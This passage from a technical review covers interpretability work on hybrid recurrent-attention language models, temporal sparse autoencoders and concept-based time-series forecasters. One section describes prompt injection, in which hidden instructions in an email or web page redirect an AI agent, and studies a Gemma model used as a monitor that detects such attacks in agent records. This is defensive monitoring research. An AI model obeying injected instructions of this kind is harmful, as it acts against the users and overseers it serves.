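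A later group of linear attention layers determines what the model looks up. In Qwen3.5-9B, ordinary attention first finds the right dictionary entry at layer 19. The researchers took two prompts with the same dictionary but different questions, and copied the output of the three layers before layer 19 from the first prompt to the second, at the final token only. The model then answered the first prompt's question in 99% of cases. Copying only the recurrent states of those three layers worked just as often. When the researchers recomputed attention without these layers' contribution, the query lost most of its selectivity for the right entry, while the stored keys hardly changed.

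Removing the same three layers left accuracy at 100%, so a removal test alone would have suggested that they don't matter. Yet the share of layer 19's attention on the right entry fell from 0.83 to 0.06. Later layers compensated because they carry a weaker signal of what is being asked. When the strong signal is present, they use it, even if it comes from another prompt. A transplant can therefore show that the model uses a component even when removal shows that the model can work without it.

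These layers play the same role in more than one design. The researchers took the corresponding layers from Qwen3.5-0.8B, which uses Gated DeltaNet, and put them into Granite-4.0-1B, which uses Mamba-2, with fitted linear maps to translate between the two. Granite's lookup accuracy was 1% without its own version of these layers and 92% with Qwen's. In the larger Qwen3.5-27B, no single group of layers could redirect the answer, but transplanting five groups together did so in 98% of cases, so testing the groups one by one would have missed the mechanism.

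Kale, Baser and Vishwanath (2026) reached a similar conclusion in *The Key Handoff* using two-step questions. If the ball belongs to Alice, and Alice is in the garden, the model has to work out "Alice" before it can answer where the ball is. The researchers copied the residual stream at the final token from one story into another, with the facts arranged so that the model's answer would show what the vector carried. Alice was in the office in the first story, so "office" would mean that the vector carried the finished answer. She was in the garden in the second, so "garden" would mean that it carried "Alice" and the model looked up her location again. The second story also mentioned a kitchen, on the same line where the first story gave Alice's location, so "kitchen" would mean that the vector carried only a position.

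In Nemotron-H, vectors taken just before the last attention layer favoured the garden, and those taken just after it favoured the office. Only 4 of the 28 layers that move information between tokens are attention layers, but they accounted for 95% of the shift towards a finished answer. The recurrent layers carry the name forward, and the attention layers use it to find the place.

### Can the recurrent state retrieve a fact?

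Studies conflict on whether the recurrent state works as a memory from which the model can look up items. Afendulev and colleagues conclude that it doesn't. Kale and colleagues tested the recurrent layers after the last attention layer, which can no longer pass anything to attention. They replaced only the recurrent state of these layers, using the state from a story in which Alice and Bob had swapped places. In four of seven hybrids, this raised the odds of the model answering with Alice's new location by a factor of 1.3 to 2.7. When they reordered the lines of the text in two of these models, the effect mostly followed the name rather than the position, as expected if the model looks Alice up.

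Much of the disagreement comes from what each study measures. Suppose a model gives the garden 50 times the probability of the kitchen. Multiplying the kitchen's odds by 2.7 still leaves the garden far ahead, so a test that scores only the final answer records no retrieval. Kale and colleagues found that their swap didn't change the top answer in normal operation. When they removed the last attention layer's contribution at the final token, the location in the swapped memory became the top answer in 22 percentage points more of the stories for Nemotron-H, but only 1.4 points more for the weakest of the four models. This also fits the state-swap results, where the answer nearly always matched the value from the KV cache.

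Exact recall therefore depends on attention in the hybrids tested so far, but the claim that the recurrent state can't retrieve anything is too strong. The effect also varies with the type of fact, since Nemotron-H showed it for places but not for room numbers. It is not known why only some hybrids show the effect. Nemotron-Nano-9B-v2 did, but the 12-billion-parameter model that NVIDIA pruned and distilled to make it did not.

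## Building time into the features

WriteSAE changed the shape of an SAE's features to fit the state of a recurrent layer, but each feature still describes a single write. Some researchers consider this a deeper problem than the features' shape. They argue that standard SAEs are the wrong tool for sequences, even in transformer language models, because they treat every token's activation as a separate example.

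When a model reads a long recipe, the fact that the text is about cooking stays relevant for hundreds of tokens, while the fact that the current word is a plural noun matters only briefly. A standard SAE's training doesn't distinguish between the two. In *Temporal Sparse Autoencoders*, Bhalla, Oesterling and colleagues (2026) point out that many SAE features respond to surface patterns such as "Sentence endings or periods". They think language models do represent broader meaning, but that the training steers SAEs away from finding it.

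### The independence argument

Lubana and colleagues reached their conclusion that SAEs assume independence over time by reading the training objective as a claim about probability. Let x_t now stand for the activation at token t. Summed over T tokens, the SAE objective is

Σ_t ‖x_t − D·z_t‖² + λ·Σ_t R(z_t)

By Bayes' rule, the most probable feature strengths given the activations are those that minimise

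−log P(x_1, …, x_T | z_1, …, z_T) − log P(z_1, …, z_T)

The first term measures how badly the features fit the activations, and with Gaussian errors it is the squared error, up to constants. The second term comes from the prior, which is what one expects of the features before seeing any data. Matching it to the sparsity penalty gives

P(z_1, …, z_T) ∝ exp(−λR(z_1)) · exp(−λR(z_2)) · … · exp(−λR(z_T))

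This prior is a product with one factor per token, so it treats feature activations at different tokens as independent. The factors all have the same form, so the expected number of active features under this prior is the same at token 5 as at token 500.

If a cooking feature is on for 1% of all tokens and each token is independent, the chance that it is on for ten tokens in a row is 0.01^10, or 10^−20. In real text, a recipe that mentions cooking at one token will probably still be about cooking at the next. If the feature stays on with probability 0.95 from each token to the next, the chance of such a run is about 0.6%. The penalty is also the same for one cooking feature that stays on for ten tokens as for ten different word features that are each on for one token, if their strengths are equal.

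Lubana and colleagues then measured activations in Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B. The intrinsic dimension, roughly the number of directions needed to describe how activations at a given position vary between texts, rose steadily with position but hardly changed in artificial data with constant statistics. They also approximated each activation as a combination of earlier ones, and 500 tokens of context explained up to 80% of its variance. By chance, 500 random directions in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions would capture only about 22% of a vector on average.

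They also prove that a tight limit on the number of active features can break up a smooth structure. If an SAE can use no more active features than the activations' local dimension, it has to describe some neighbouring activations with different sets of features. This becomes more likely later in a text, as the intrinsic dimension grows. The problem is less severe for a BatchTopK SAE, the main baseline in the experiments below, because it fixes only the average number of active features over a batch, so it can use more of them late in a text if that reduces the error.

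An SAE can find features that last despite its prior. In *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders*, Luo, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik (2026) measured how strongly later activations still pointed in the direction of an ordinary SAE's feature after it had activated. They compared real documents with sentences shuffled together from different documents. In their fitted curves, the signal in real documents after 64 tokens was about 26% of its level one token after the feature activated, compared with 2% to 3% in shuffled text.

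They also let each feature's strength at the previous token help reconstruct the current activation. This removed 0.89% of a BatchTopK SAE's error on the small model Pythia-160M and 0.40% on Gemma-2-2B. The correction lets a feature add back only its own direction, so it may miss some of the available information. Still, gains this small suggest that leaving time out of an SAE reduces its accuracy only slightly. The main argument against standard SAEs is therefore about which features they learn.

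### Temporal Feature Analysis

Temporal Feature Analysis, the method of Lubana and colleagues, splits each activation into a part that the context can account for and a part that is new:

x_t = D·z_{p,t} + D·z_{n,t}

The predictable code z_{p,t} comes from an attention layer, which takes a weighted average of the codes of earlier tokens. An ordinary sparse encoder then describes whatever is left:

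z_{n,t} = σ(Dᵀ(x_t − D·z_{p,t}))

where σ keeps only the strongest features. Training minimises the error of the two parts together, but applies the sparsity penalty only to the novel code. Suppose that three earlier tokens had strengths of 2, 4 and 4 on some feature, and that attention gives them weights of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.4. The predictable part is then 3.6. If the current activation calls for a strength of 5, the novel part supplies the remaining 1.4.

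The name "predictable" is slightly misleading because the current activation serves as the attention query and so helps choose which earlier tokens to average. The predictable code therefore shows what earlier tokens can account for once the current activation is known, and isn't a forecast.

On Gemma-2-2B, the method explained 73% of the variance in activations on stories, 79% on web text and 75% on code, compared with 72%, 79% and 75% for a BatchTopK SAE. The predictable part made up 74% to 81% of the reconstruction's size, but on its own it explained only 11% to 17% of the variance, while the novel part explained 64% to 66%. The novel part, which works like an ordinary SAE, therefore still captures most of what distinguishes one activation from another.

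To test whether the split separates slow information from fast, Lubana and colleagues used a Fourier transform to divide the activations into slow and fast components of equal energy. They then measured how far each code agreed with each component about which tokens are similar, on a scale from 0 to 1:

| Code | Slow component | Fast component |
|---|---|---|
| Predictable | 0.75 | 0.18 |
| Novel | 0.19 | 0.75 |
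| Standard SAEs | 0.35–0.37 | 0.54 |

The standard SAEs are biased towards the fast component, as predicted. The predictable code's high score is harder to interpret, because averaging over earlier tokens smooths almost any signal. A useful comparison would be a standard SAE whose output is averaged over time in the same way.

Lubana and colleagues next compared the codes of pairs of tokens in 50 GPT-5-written stories with clear event boundaries. For the predictable code, the average similarity was 0.56 within an event and about zero across events. For standard SAEs, it was 0.12 to 0.33 within and 0.01 to 0.19 across. But tokens from the same event also tend to be closer together in the text, so a code that merely changed slowly would show a similar pattern. Comparing pairs of tokens the same distance apart, with and without a boundary between them, would separate the effect of event boundaries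 from the effect of distance.

Garden path sentences mislead the reader at first. In "The old man the boat", "man" looks like a noun but turns out to be the verb. Lubana and colleagues had GPT-5 write 50 such sentences, with unambiguous versions such as "The sailors man the boat". For each sentence, they compared the average codes of the subject, verb and object phrases. The similarities between standard SAE codes changed a lot from one version to the other, while those between predictable codes hardly changed. Clustering the predictable codes also grouped the words according to the correct reading.

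They take the stable similarities as a sign that the predictable code keeps both readings available until the object arrives. But a code with little information about individual words would also be stable, so the clusters are better evidence that both readings remain available.

Lubana and colleagues also acknowledge that their method still assumes independence over time, now for the novel parts. This assumption is often wrong, as when a story changes scene and several tokens in a row bring related new information. Training on Llama also often failed at a late stage, with the novel part taking over the whole reconstruction, until they replaced TopK with BatchTopK. In a layer about 81% of the way through Llama, the predictable part never came to dominate. They suggest that deep layers may discard context that the next token doesn't need, in which case a standard SAE's assumptions might suit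 those layers.

### T-SAE

The conference version of Lubana and colleagues' paper calls their method "Temporal SAE", but it is a different method from Bhalla and colleagues' T-SAE. The T-SAE processes one activation at a time, like a standard SAE, and differs from it only in training.

Bhalla and colleagues assume that high-level properties of a text, such as its topic, stay roughly constant from token to token, while low-level ones, such as grammar, change quickly. They assign 20% of the features to a high-level group and the rest to a low-level group. Training then minimises three things together: the error when only the high-level features reconstruct the activation, the error when all the features do, and a contrastive loss on the high-level features. For a batch of N pairs of adjacent tokens taken from different texts, the contrastive loss is

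−(1/N)·Σ_i log [ exp(s(z_t^i, z_{t−1}^i)) / Σ_j exp(s(z_t^i, z_{t−1}^j)) ]

plus the same expression with the two tokens in each pair swapped. Here z_t^i is the high-level code of the current token in text i, and s is the cosine similarity. The loss is low if a token's code resembles that of the previous token in its own text more than those in other texts.

In a batch of two texts, the loss for a token is 0.37 if its similarity is 0.9 to its own predecessor and 0.1 to the one in the other text. If the similarity is 0.9 to both, the loss rises to 0.69. Features that never change, even between texts, therefore do badly despite being perfectly smooth.

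On Gemma-2-2B, T-SAE explained 75% of the variance, compared with 76% for a BatchTopK SAE and 75% for a Matryoshka SAE, which uses the same two-part reconstruction without the contrastive loss. Bhalla and colleagues measured smoothness by each feature's largest jump between adjacent tokens, relative to the change in the activation, so lower scores mean smoother features. T-SAE's high-level features scored 0.10, its low-level features 0.15 and the BatchTopK SAE 0.13.

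Probes on T-SAE features were better than probes on the other SAEs at identifying the subject of an exam question and which question a token came from. They were about as good at identifying parts of speech. Because the T-SAE was trained without these labels, the probe results are better evidence than the smoothness scores, which measure something close to what the T-SAE was trained to optimize.

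Bhalla and colleagues used T-SAE features to compare the chosen and rejected responses in Anthropic's harmlessness data, where people pick the less harmful of two chatbot responses. Features for crime and violence were more active in the rejected responses, as expected, but so were features for formal language and quotations, which seemed irrelevant. This led the researchers to notice that the rejected responses were longer, a flaw in the data. When one response was harmful and the other merely unhelpful, people had usually chosen the unhelpful one, which was often a single irrelevant sentence. Anyone can confirm the difference in length without an SAE, so the finding doesn't depend on the features. In the same comparison, a Matryoshka SAE highlighted features such as "specific bicycle components".

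T-SAE finds different features depending on which tokens are compared. When Bhalla and colleagues paired each token with a random one from the previous 25 or so, probes using five features became 11 points better at identifying the question and 10 points worse at identifying parts of speech. They advise users to decide what kind of feature they want before choosing the pairs.

### Persistent SAEs

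Both of these methods decide in advance which part of the code should change slowly. Luo and colleagues instead let training set a timescale for each feature. Their Persistent SAE computes sparse strengths a_j(t) for each token, as a standard SAE does, and feeds them into a running state:

h_j(t) = λ_j·h_j(t−1) + (1 − λ_j)·a_j(t)

The decoder reconstructs the activation from the states h. Each λ_j is a learned number between 0 and 0.999 and is unrelated to the weight of the sparsity penalty. If retaining a feature helps reconstruct later activations, training raises its λ_j.

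This is the scalar model again, with a = λ_j and b = 1 − λ_j. Suppose a feature with λ = 0.9 activates at strength 1 for ten tokens and then stops. Its state is 0.1 after the first token, 0.19 after the second and 0.65 after the tenth. Ten tokens after the activation stops, the state has fallen to 0.23. The feature's memory length is 9.5 tokens, the same as for an eigenvalue of 0.9. With λ = 0.1, the state reaches 0.9 at the first token, and one token after the activation stops it has fallen to about 0.1.

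Most of the learned timescales were very short. On Pythia-160M, the median λ was about 0.13, and 95% of features had a λ below about 0.45, which corresponds to a memory length of 1.3 tokens. The median was higher in larger models, reaching 0.34 in Pythia-12B. Luo and colleagues call the 1% of features with the highest λ "slow". In Gemma-2-2B, these included features for cosmology and for ethnic conflict. Fast features responded to specific strings, such as the word "In" at the start of a sentence.

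To test what the slow features capture, the researchers joined exam questions on different subjects into one text and trained probes to identify the current subject. On Gemma, probes on the slowest 1% of features reached an area under the ROC curve (AUC) of 0.80, where chance is 0.5. Probes on all the features reached 0.83, and probes on a random 1% of an ordinary BatchTopK SAE's features reached 0.52. Choosing features by λ worked nearly as well as choosing them using the subject labels.

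Luo and colleagues also tried the method on prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in an email or web page that an AI agent reads. They used Gemma-2-2B as a monitor to read records of a Llama agent's work. They included only attacks that had failed, so that a probe couldn't succeed just by detecting the harmful action. They trained probes at the end of the injected text and tested them up to 350 tokens later. Fast features and standard SAEs detected the injection best at first but then fell towards chance, while slow features kept a clearer signal.

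The carried state can hardly explain a signal that lasts 350 tokens. Luo and colleagues' example slow features for Gemma have λ between 0.77 and 0.92, which gives memory lengths of 4 to 12 tokens. A memory length of 350 tokens would require a λ of about 0.997. Luo and colleagues suggest that the signal comes partly from the carried state and partly from the same features activating again. Unless some slow features have a far higher λ than these examples, the signal must come almost entirely from new activations. The language model would then be keeping the information, and the SAE would be detecting it repeatedly.

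### Smoothness from the model or from the method

A Persistent SAE produces smooth states whether or not the underlying features are smooth. On Gemma, the states of the slow features had a smoothness score of 0.03 (lower is smoother), but the strengths that fed into them scored 0.26, compared with 0.14 for a standard SAE. Luo and colleagues acknowledge that the states are smooth "partly by construction".

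To find out what joint training adds, they took an ordinary BatchTopK SAE and averaged its output over time, with the same λ for every feature. This is close to the comparison that the Fourier test of Temporal Feature Analysis lacked. The AUC for identifying the subject on Gemma was as follows:

| Method | 1% of features | 10% | All features |
|---|---|---|---|
| BatchTopK SAE | 0.52 | 0.62 | 0.79 |
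| BatchTopK SAE, averaged with λ = 0.9 | 0.64 | 0.78 | 0.91 |
| Persistent SAE, slowest features first | 0.80 | 0.81 | 0.83 |

The Persistent SAE does much better than plain averaging when the probe can use only a few features, but averaging does better when the probe can use all of them. Averaging cuts the reconstruction's explained variance from 73% to 25%, or to 33% with a refitted decoder. However, an analyst who only wants to know the topic doesn't need a reconstruction, and could keep the ordinary SAE for producing one. The main advantage of learning the timescales is a short list of features to inspect.

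T-SAE is less open to this objection. Its encoder has no memory, so a feature can stay on across many tokens only if each token's activation contains something that turns it on. The contrastive loss determines which directions the SAE learns, but it can't add information from earlier tokens.

Smoothness may also be the wrong goal for some features. Der, Kamath and Thompson (2026), in *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution*, observe that features for concepts often activate at scattered positions rather than on neighbouring tokens. They average the activations over each conversation turn and train an ordinary SAE on the averages. One of their test responses wrongly gave 95 as the highest number below 100 without the digit 9. The turn-averaged SAE had an active feature for incorrect answers to such puzzles, while the per-token SAE's active features covered only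 digits and numerical reasoning. Der and colleagues chose their examples by hand to illustrate the contrast, so the examples don't show how often the method does better.

Averaging over a turn discards the order of the tokens and most of the detail. The turn-averaged SAE failed to reconstruct individual tokens, with an error larger than the activations themselves. A nested version, in which half the features also have to reconstruct the turn's average, had almost the same error on individual tokens as a standard SAE (0.167 against 0.162).

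### Retraining the rival methods

Luo and colleagues also retrained the other two methods on Gemma-2-2B, with the same number of features and training tokens for each. They had a method of their own to promote, so this isn't a neutral replication, but it is a useful check. The table shows the share of variance explained:

| Method | In its own paper | BatchTopK SAE in that paper | Retrained by Luo and colleagues |
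|---|---|---|---|
| Temporal Feature Analysis | 0.73–0.79 | 0.72–0.79 | 0.62 |
| T-SAE | 0.75 | 0.76 | 0.70 |

Luo and colleagues' own BatchTopK SAE and Persistent SAE both reached 0.73. The gap for Temporal Feature Analysis is large, but the comparison may be unfair to it. Its attention layer adds about 1.07 billion parameters, and Luo and colleagues trained it on 0.5 billion tokens, half as many as Lubana and colleagues used. The Persistent SAE also has an advantage, because its decoder reads about 560 non-zero states per token, compared with about 20 for a standard SAE. When Luo and colleagues limited every decoder to the 20 largest values, the Persistent SAE explained 69% of the variance and the BatchTopK SAE 72%.

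T-SAE's central result held up only in part when Luo and colleagues retrained the model. On Gemma, the high-level and low-level groups had the same smoothness scores as in the original, 0.10 and 0.15. On Pythia-160M, the order reversed: Bhalla and colleagues had reported 0.09 for the high-level group and 0.17 for the low-level group, but the retrained groups scored 0.18 and 0.11. Luo and colleagues don't explain the reversal. The groups also didn't differ clearly in how long the signal lasted after a feature activated. Anyone who trains a T-SAE should therefore check that its "high-level" features are the slower ones.

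*Crosscoding Through Time* makes a wider comparison with a new benchmark, TempBench. It also introduces another remedy, temporal crosscoders, which learn features across several token positions. They came first on both of the benchmark's synthetic tasks and on two of its four real-world tasks, more first places than any other design. Here too, though, the same researchers created the method and the benchmark.

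### Causal tests

Most of the evidence so far shows only that a code correlates with topics, events or subjects. A few studies also changed the features and watched the output.

Lubana and colleagues ran one causal test of the predictable codes. They gave Gemma a 500-token random walk over a graph whose nodes were ordinary words, such as "apple" and "car". The model learned from the walk which words could follow which, and the predictable codes formed a map of the graph. The researchers then replaced the last token's position on this map with that of another node. If the model uses the map, it should now predict the new node's neighbours. It did so for four of the nine nodes, and for none when the researchers used the other codes instead. They left systematic causal tests to future work.

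Bhalla and colleagues steered Gemma with 30 features and had Llama-3.3-70B judge whether the text expressed the feature and whether it stayed coherent. T-SAE gave a better trade-off between the two than the other SAEs, including the best one publicly available for that model. Strong steering with ordinary features often made the model repeat a word, whereas T-SAE's high-level features changed the subject of the text. But steering adds the same direction at every token, which suits features trained to stay active across tokens. The test also doesn't show whether the model relies on these directions when it isn't being steered, only that they work well for steering.

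Reasoning models sometimes backtrack, abandoning one line of thought and trying another. Temporal crosscoders detected backtracking at a 40% higher rate than ordinary SAEs and were 15% more effective at inducing it.

In the prompt injection study, Luo and colleagues asked the monitor whether the record contained an attack, then pushed its activation along a direction built from the slow features. This made the monitor more likely to answer "yes" at every distance from the injection. Directions from standard SAEs had small or negative effects. The intervention changed the monitor's answer but not the behaviour of the agent that had read the injected text.

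The clearest negative result comes from video models. In several experiments, *Detecting Temporal Concepts in Video Transformers via a No-False-Positives Test* (2026) did not find that SAE features tracking change over time mattered more than other features for tasks that depend on time. One experiment erased the temporal features' directions from the activations as the model classified 1,740 videos, and erased non-temporal features as a control. The test used to identify temporal features may have missed some, or the SAE may not have captured them properly, so the result doesn't prove that the model ignores them.

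*Interpreting Video Representations with Spatio-Temporal Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports a more positive-looking result for an SAE trained with a contrastive loss over successive frames. Removing 10 of its features cut a probe's accuracy at recognising actions from 20.2% to 10.9%. With a standard SAE, removing 50 features cut it only from 19.1% to 16.3%. The contrastive loss concentrated the useful information in a few features, which makes them easier to find. But the researchers removed the features from the probe's input, not from the video model, so the drop shows only what the probe depends on.

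Other researchers have begun to use these tools. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) uses T-SAE to follow reasoning features during reinforcement learning, because reasoning unfolds over many tokens. This use also requires the features to keep their meaning as training changes the model's weights, and smoothness from one token to the next does not guarantee that.

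## Forecasting models: finding concepts after training or building them in

In a language model, an analyst can often tell what a feature stands for by reading the words that activate it. Forecasting models take in numbers, such as hourly electricity loads, so the analyst first needs terms for the patterns in them, such as "upward trend", "daily cycle" or "sudden jump". Some researchers train a forecaster in the usual way and then search its activations for features that match such terms, while others want the forecaster to compute with experts' concepts from the start.

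### Features inside Chronos

Much of the search for concepts after training concerns time series foundation models, which are networks trained on many kinds of series so that they can forecast a new one without further training. SAEs find recognisable features in them. *Finding the Zeitgeist in Time Series Foundation Models* (2026) reports sparse features that align with coherent temporal patterns, and *TimeSAE* (2026) reports that steering single features in the MOMENT model has predictable effects.

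Mishra (2026), in *Dissecting Chronos*, studied Chronos-T5-Large, a 710-million-parameter model that sorts each value of a series into one of 4,096 bins and treats the bins as tokens. A 24-layer encoder processes the history, and a 24-layer decoder produces the forecast. Mishra trained SAEs, each with 8,192 features, at three points in the encoder and three in the decoder. To label the features, Mishra ran the model on artificial series with known properties and looked for the property that best matched each feature's activity. Only 17% of the features matched any property well enough to get a label, and in the decoder the share was at most 5.5%.

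Mishra then removed single features in the encoder and measured the change in the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), an error measure for probabilistic forecasts on which lower is better:

| Encoder layer | Features with a label | Most common labels | Median rise in CRPS | Largest rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Block 5 (early) | 4.9% | high frequency, high volatility | 0.95 | 26.32 |
| Block 11 (middle) | 25.8% | upward level shift, noise | 1.26 | 38.61 |
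| Block 23 (last) | 59.8% | seasonality, upward level shift | 2.98 | 11.65 |

The table covers 64 features per layer. A further run tested 200 features in the last layer, bringing the total to 392 ablations, and every one made the forecast worse. Mishra concludes that the model uses each of these features and can't recover an ablated feature's information from the others.

The 100% result is weaker evidence than it seems. To remove a feature, Mishra set its strength to zero, rebuilt the activation from the remaining features, and put the rebuilt activation into the model. An SAE never rebuilds an activation perfectly, so this step adds error even when no feature is removed. Mishra compared each result with the original forecast but reports no run that rebuilt the activation with all features kept.

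In the run with 200 features, each removal raised the CRPS by almost the same amount, 2.37 on average with a standard deviation of 0.03. When Mishra removed more and more features together, the CRPS barely changed, going from 3.59 to 3.58. If each feature contributed separately to the forecast, removing all 200 should have raised the CRPS far more than removing a few. The simplest explanation is that nearly all of the 2.37 increase came from inserting the SAE. In that case, even a feature that the model never uses would have passed the test.

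Damage common to all removals can't explain large differences within a layer, though. The worst removal at block 11 did 30 times as much damage as the median one, so a few features there probably matter. Mishra takes this as a sign that Chronos relies more on detecting abrupt changes than on recognising cycles. The evidence comes from one family of datasets, with only four sampled forecasts for each stretch of data.

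The labels also need a control, because some of Mishra's matches may reflect the data rather than anything Chronos learned. Even an untrained network's activations change when its input jumps or becomes volatile, and Yıldırım (2026), in *Superposition Is Not Necessary*, cites a finding that SAEs extract seemingly interpretable features from transformers with random weights. Repeating the labelling on an untrained copy of Chronos would show how many of the matches arise without training.

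Forecasting models also seem to have many parts they can do without. In *Exploring Representations and Interventions in Time Series Foundation Models*, Wiliński, Goswami and colleagues (2025) found blocks of layers with similar representations. In *Universal Redundancies in Time Series Foundation Models*, Bao, Vattikuti and colleagues (2026) deleted whole layers from several leading models, including Chronos, and found that removing the middle layers did the least harm. On a standard benchmark, removing 28% of the attention heads and some feed-forward blocks reduced performance by 6% or less.

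This is compatible with Mishra's finding that some features in the middle of the encoder are critical. Deleting a layer removes only what that layer adds, while Mishra edited the residual stream, which also holds the output of earlier layers. So a feature found at block 11 may have come from an earlier layer.

Bao and colleagues also compared the effects of removing different kinds of attention heads from Chronos, the kind of comparison that the 392 ablations lack. Chronos often copies stretches of its context into the forecast. Removing a single sharply focused head could break this copying, while removing heads that spread their attention widely left it intact.

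### Do forecasters need so many features?

People usually train SAEs because of superposition, in which a model stores more features than it has dimensions. Yıldırım tested for superposition in a small forecaster, a one-layer version of the forecasting transformer PatchTST. It came close to the published results for a three-layer version on most of the benchmarks. Yıldırım then trained SAEs on the model's feed-forward activations, with 0.5, 1 and 4 times as many features as the activations have dimensions. If the activations held more features than dimensions, the largest SAE should have preserved the forecasts much better than the smallest.

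The average difference between them was 0.214%. Multiplying the ten most active features by five moved the forecasts by only about 0.03 standard deviations of the data.

On the four datasets of electricity transformer temperatures, the quality of the reconstruction could hardly affect these results, because deleting the feed-forward output altogether changed the error by between −1% and +8%. The electricity consumption dataset is a better test, because deleting the output raised the error by 131% at the shortest forecast length. At that length, replacing the output with the largest SAE's reconstruction raised the error by 2.9%. Using the smallest SAE instead, which has half as many features as its input has dimensions, raised the error by 3.3%, so even that SAE retained nearly everything the forecast needed.

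An analyst has little reason to train a large SAE on a model like this, and might learn as much from the original neurons. Chronos could be different, because it has 1,024 dimensions and learned from many kinds of data. Yıldırım claims only that competitive accuracy on the usual benchmarks doesn't require superposition. About 4,400 features were active in Mishra's SAE for the last encoder layer of Chronos, but this doesn't prove superposition, because most features in Yıldırım's largest dictionaries were also active and didn't improve the forecasts.

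### Computing with the engineer's variables

De Felice, D'Elia and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, object to searching for concepts after training. They argue that any match between a feature and a human concept is "incidental" because nothing in the training required it. They also object to input attribution, because a clinician thinks about the onset of tachycardia, not about "timestep 47". Some attribution methods avoid this problem. For example, *GRAIL* (Menadjiev, Shen and colleagues, 2026) scores the named waves of a heartbeat. De Felice and colleagues want models to have semantic alignment, meaning that their internal variables, and the relations between them, correspond to those that experts reason with.

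They describe a model in three steps. An encoder turns the readings so far into values u_t, a propagation step computes the next state z_{t+1}, and a decoder turns that state into a prediction. The encoder and the propagation step each have their own kind of concept:

- An instantaneous concept describes the system up to now. Its future course is undefined, unpredictable from the data or irrelevant to the task.
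- A dynamic concept is one whose future values the user wants to predict and can infer from the readings so far.

In their example, an engineer monitors a machine by its temperature. Overheating, meaning that the temperature is above a critical threshold, is an instantaneous concept. Thermal stress, the cumulative exposure to heat, is a dynamic one, and stress in turn causes wear. An aligned model could compute

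overheating_t = 1 if x_t > α, otherwise 0

stress_{t+1} = g(stress_t)

wear_{t+1} = f(stress_t)

and predict failure from a weighted sum of the three. A network estimates the current stress from past temperatures, and training also fits g and f.

Formally, alignment requires

P(u_t = C_t | x_0, …, x_t) = 1 for instantaneous concepts

P(z_{t+1} = C_{t+1} | x_0, …, x_t) = 1 for dynamic concepts

where C is the concept's value as the expert would infer it from the same readings. The second condition has no counterpart in models for single images, and accurate failure forecasts don't ensure that it holds. Suppose the model correctly estimates a stress of 10, and the true stress then rises to 20. The propagation step could output 40 instead, and the failure forecast would still be right if the decoder gave stress half the weight. An engineer who read the 40 as thermal stress would be misled, and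 feeding it into the next step could make the error grow. De Felice and colleagues therefore propose a training objective with three terms, for the error in the prediction, in the current concepts and in the propagated concepts.

They also require the relations between concepts to satisfy constraints that an expert accepts. Such constraints are easy to get wrong. Because heat damage is irreversible, the engineer needs g(stress) never to be less than stress. They instead suggest making g non-decreasing, but g(stress) = 0.5·stress is non-decreasing and halves the stress at every step.

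### Concepts under drift

De Felice and colleagues assume that the data come from a stationary process and that each concept keeps the same meaning, but both assumptions can fail under drift. They argue that fixed meanings are not a limitation, because people can intervene reliably only if they know that a concept will keep meaning what they think it means. They also expect models built on stable concepts to cope better with changing data, but they offer no experiment to support this.

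Their reply addresses how the engineer understands a concept but not how the model computes it. Suppose α is 90 °C and the operator installs a part that tolerates 110 °C. "Overheating" still means "too hot for this machine", but the model reports it at 100 °C, when nothing is wrong. The aligned design is easier to correct because the engineer can find the threshold and change it. The network that estimates thermal stress has no such setting, so correcting it would probably take new labelled data.

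Existing designs often fix their concepts or relations in advance. *A Self-Explainable Model of Long Time Series* (Wang, Cheng and Suo, 2025) introduces EXCAP, in which each output depends only on the inputs that a causal graph lists as its causes. Wang and colleagues keep the graph fixed during training because updating it could make training unstable. If the causes change later, the model will keep using the old ones.

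In an early experiment, van Sprang, Acar and Zuidema (*Enforcing Interpretability in Time Series Transformers*, 2024) trained a forecasting transformer so that one part of a middle layer resembled the output of a simple linear model and another part resembled the hour of the day. To test whether they could repair the model's forecasts after the data changed, they gave it timestamps that were wrong by up to 23 hours and corrected only the hour-of-day part. When that part was in a feed-forward block, the error returned almost to normal without retraining. When it was in an attention block, the correction made forecasts worse for small shifts, even though the part resembled the hour of the day more closely (0.99 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.77 in the feed-forward block). A close resemblance therefore didn't guarantee that correcting the part would improve the forecasts. The repair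 also requires knowing the size of the shift, which is enough to correct the timestamps directly.

A model can at least signal that new data don't fit its concepts. ConceptTime, a classifier that Abeywickrama, Eldele and colleagues (2026) present in *Predictive Surprise as Self-Grounding Concept Bottleneck for Interpretable Time Series*, uses a frozen forecaster to cut a series into segments at points where the next value is surprising. It groups segments that deviate from the forecasts in similar ways, and each group serves as a concept. For a new series, it computes

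F = exp(−d/τ)

where d is the average distance from the segments to their nearest concepts and τ is the median distance in the training data. A series with d = τ scores 0.37, and one with d = 3τ scores 0.05. In the best case, this score separated unfamiliar inputs from familiar ones with an AUC of 0.99. But it depends only on the inputs, so it would miss real drift, in which familiar inputs start to lead to different outcomes. The groups also get their names only after training, which is the practice that De Felice and colleagues criticise.

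### What concepts cost in accuracy

De Felice and colleagues argue that the trade-off between accuracy and interpretability is overstated. They cite concept-based models, mostly for static data, that are as accurate as ordinary networks, and say that an extra pathway for information the named concepts don't cover can recover lost accuracy while preserving interpretability. On some forecasting benchmarks, it seems possible to have interpretability without losing accuracy. In van Sprang and colleagues' comparison, the simple linear model had a lower squared error than every transformer on four of six datasets.

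Jiang, Chen and Liu (2026), in *ConceptTS*, provide a harder test with a model that forecasts fine-particle pollution (PM2.5) in Beijing. A language model proposes named concepts, such as "is the sub-window cold?", and writes a line of code that labels the training data for each one. The forecaster learns to estimate how far each concept applies, from 0 to 1, and builds its forecast from these values. It also has a bypass for unnamed information, which training penalises to a chosen degree. The table gives the mean absolute error at one site, in micrograms per cubic metre:

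| Penalty on the bypass | Full model | Same model with concepts only |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 12.71 | 33.07 |
| 0.1 | 13.65 | 18.75 |
| 1 | 15.35 | 15.43 |

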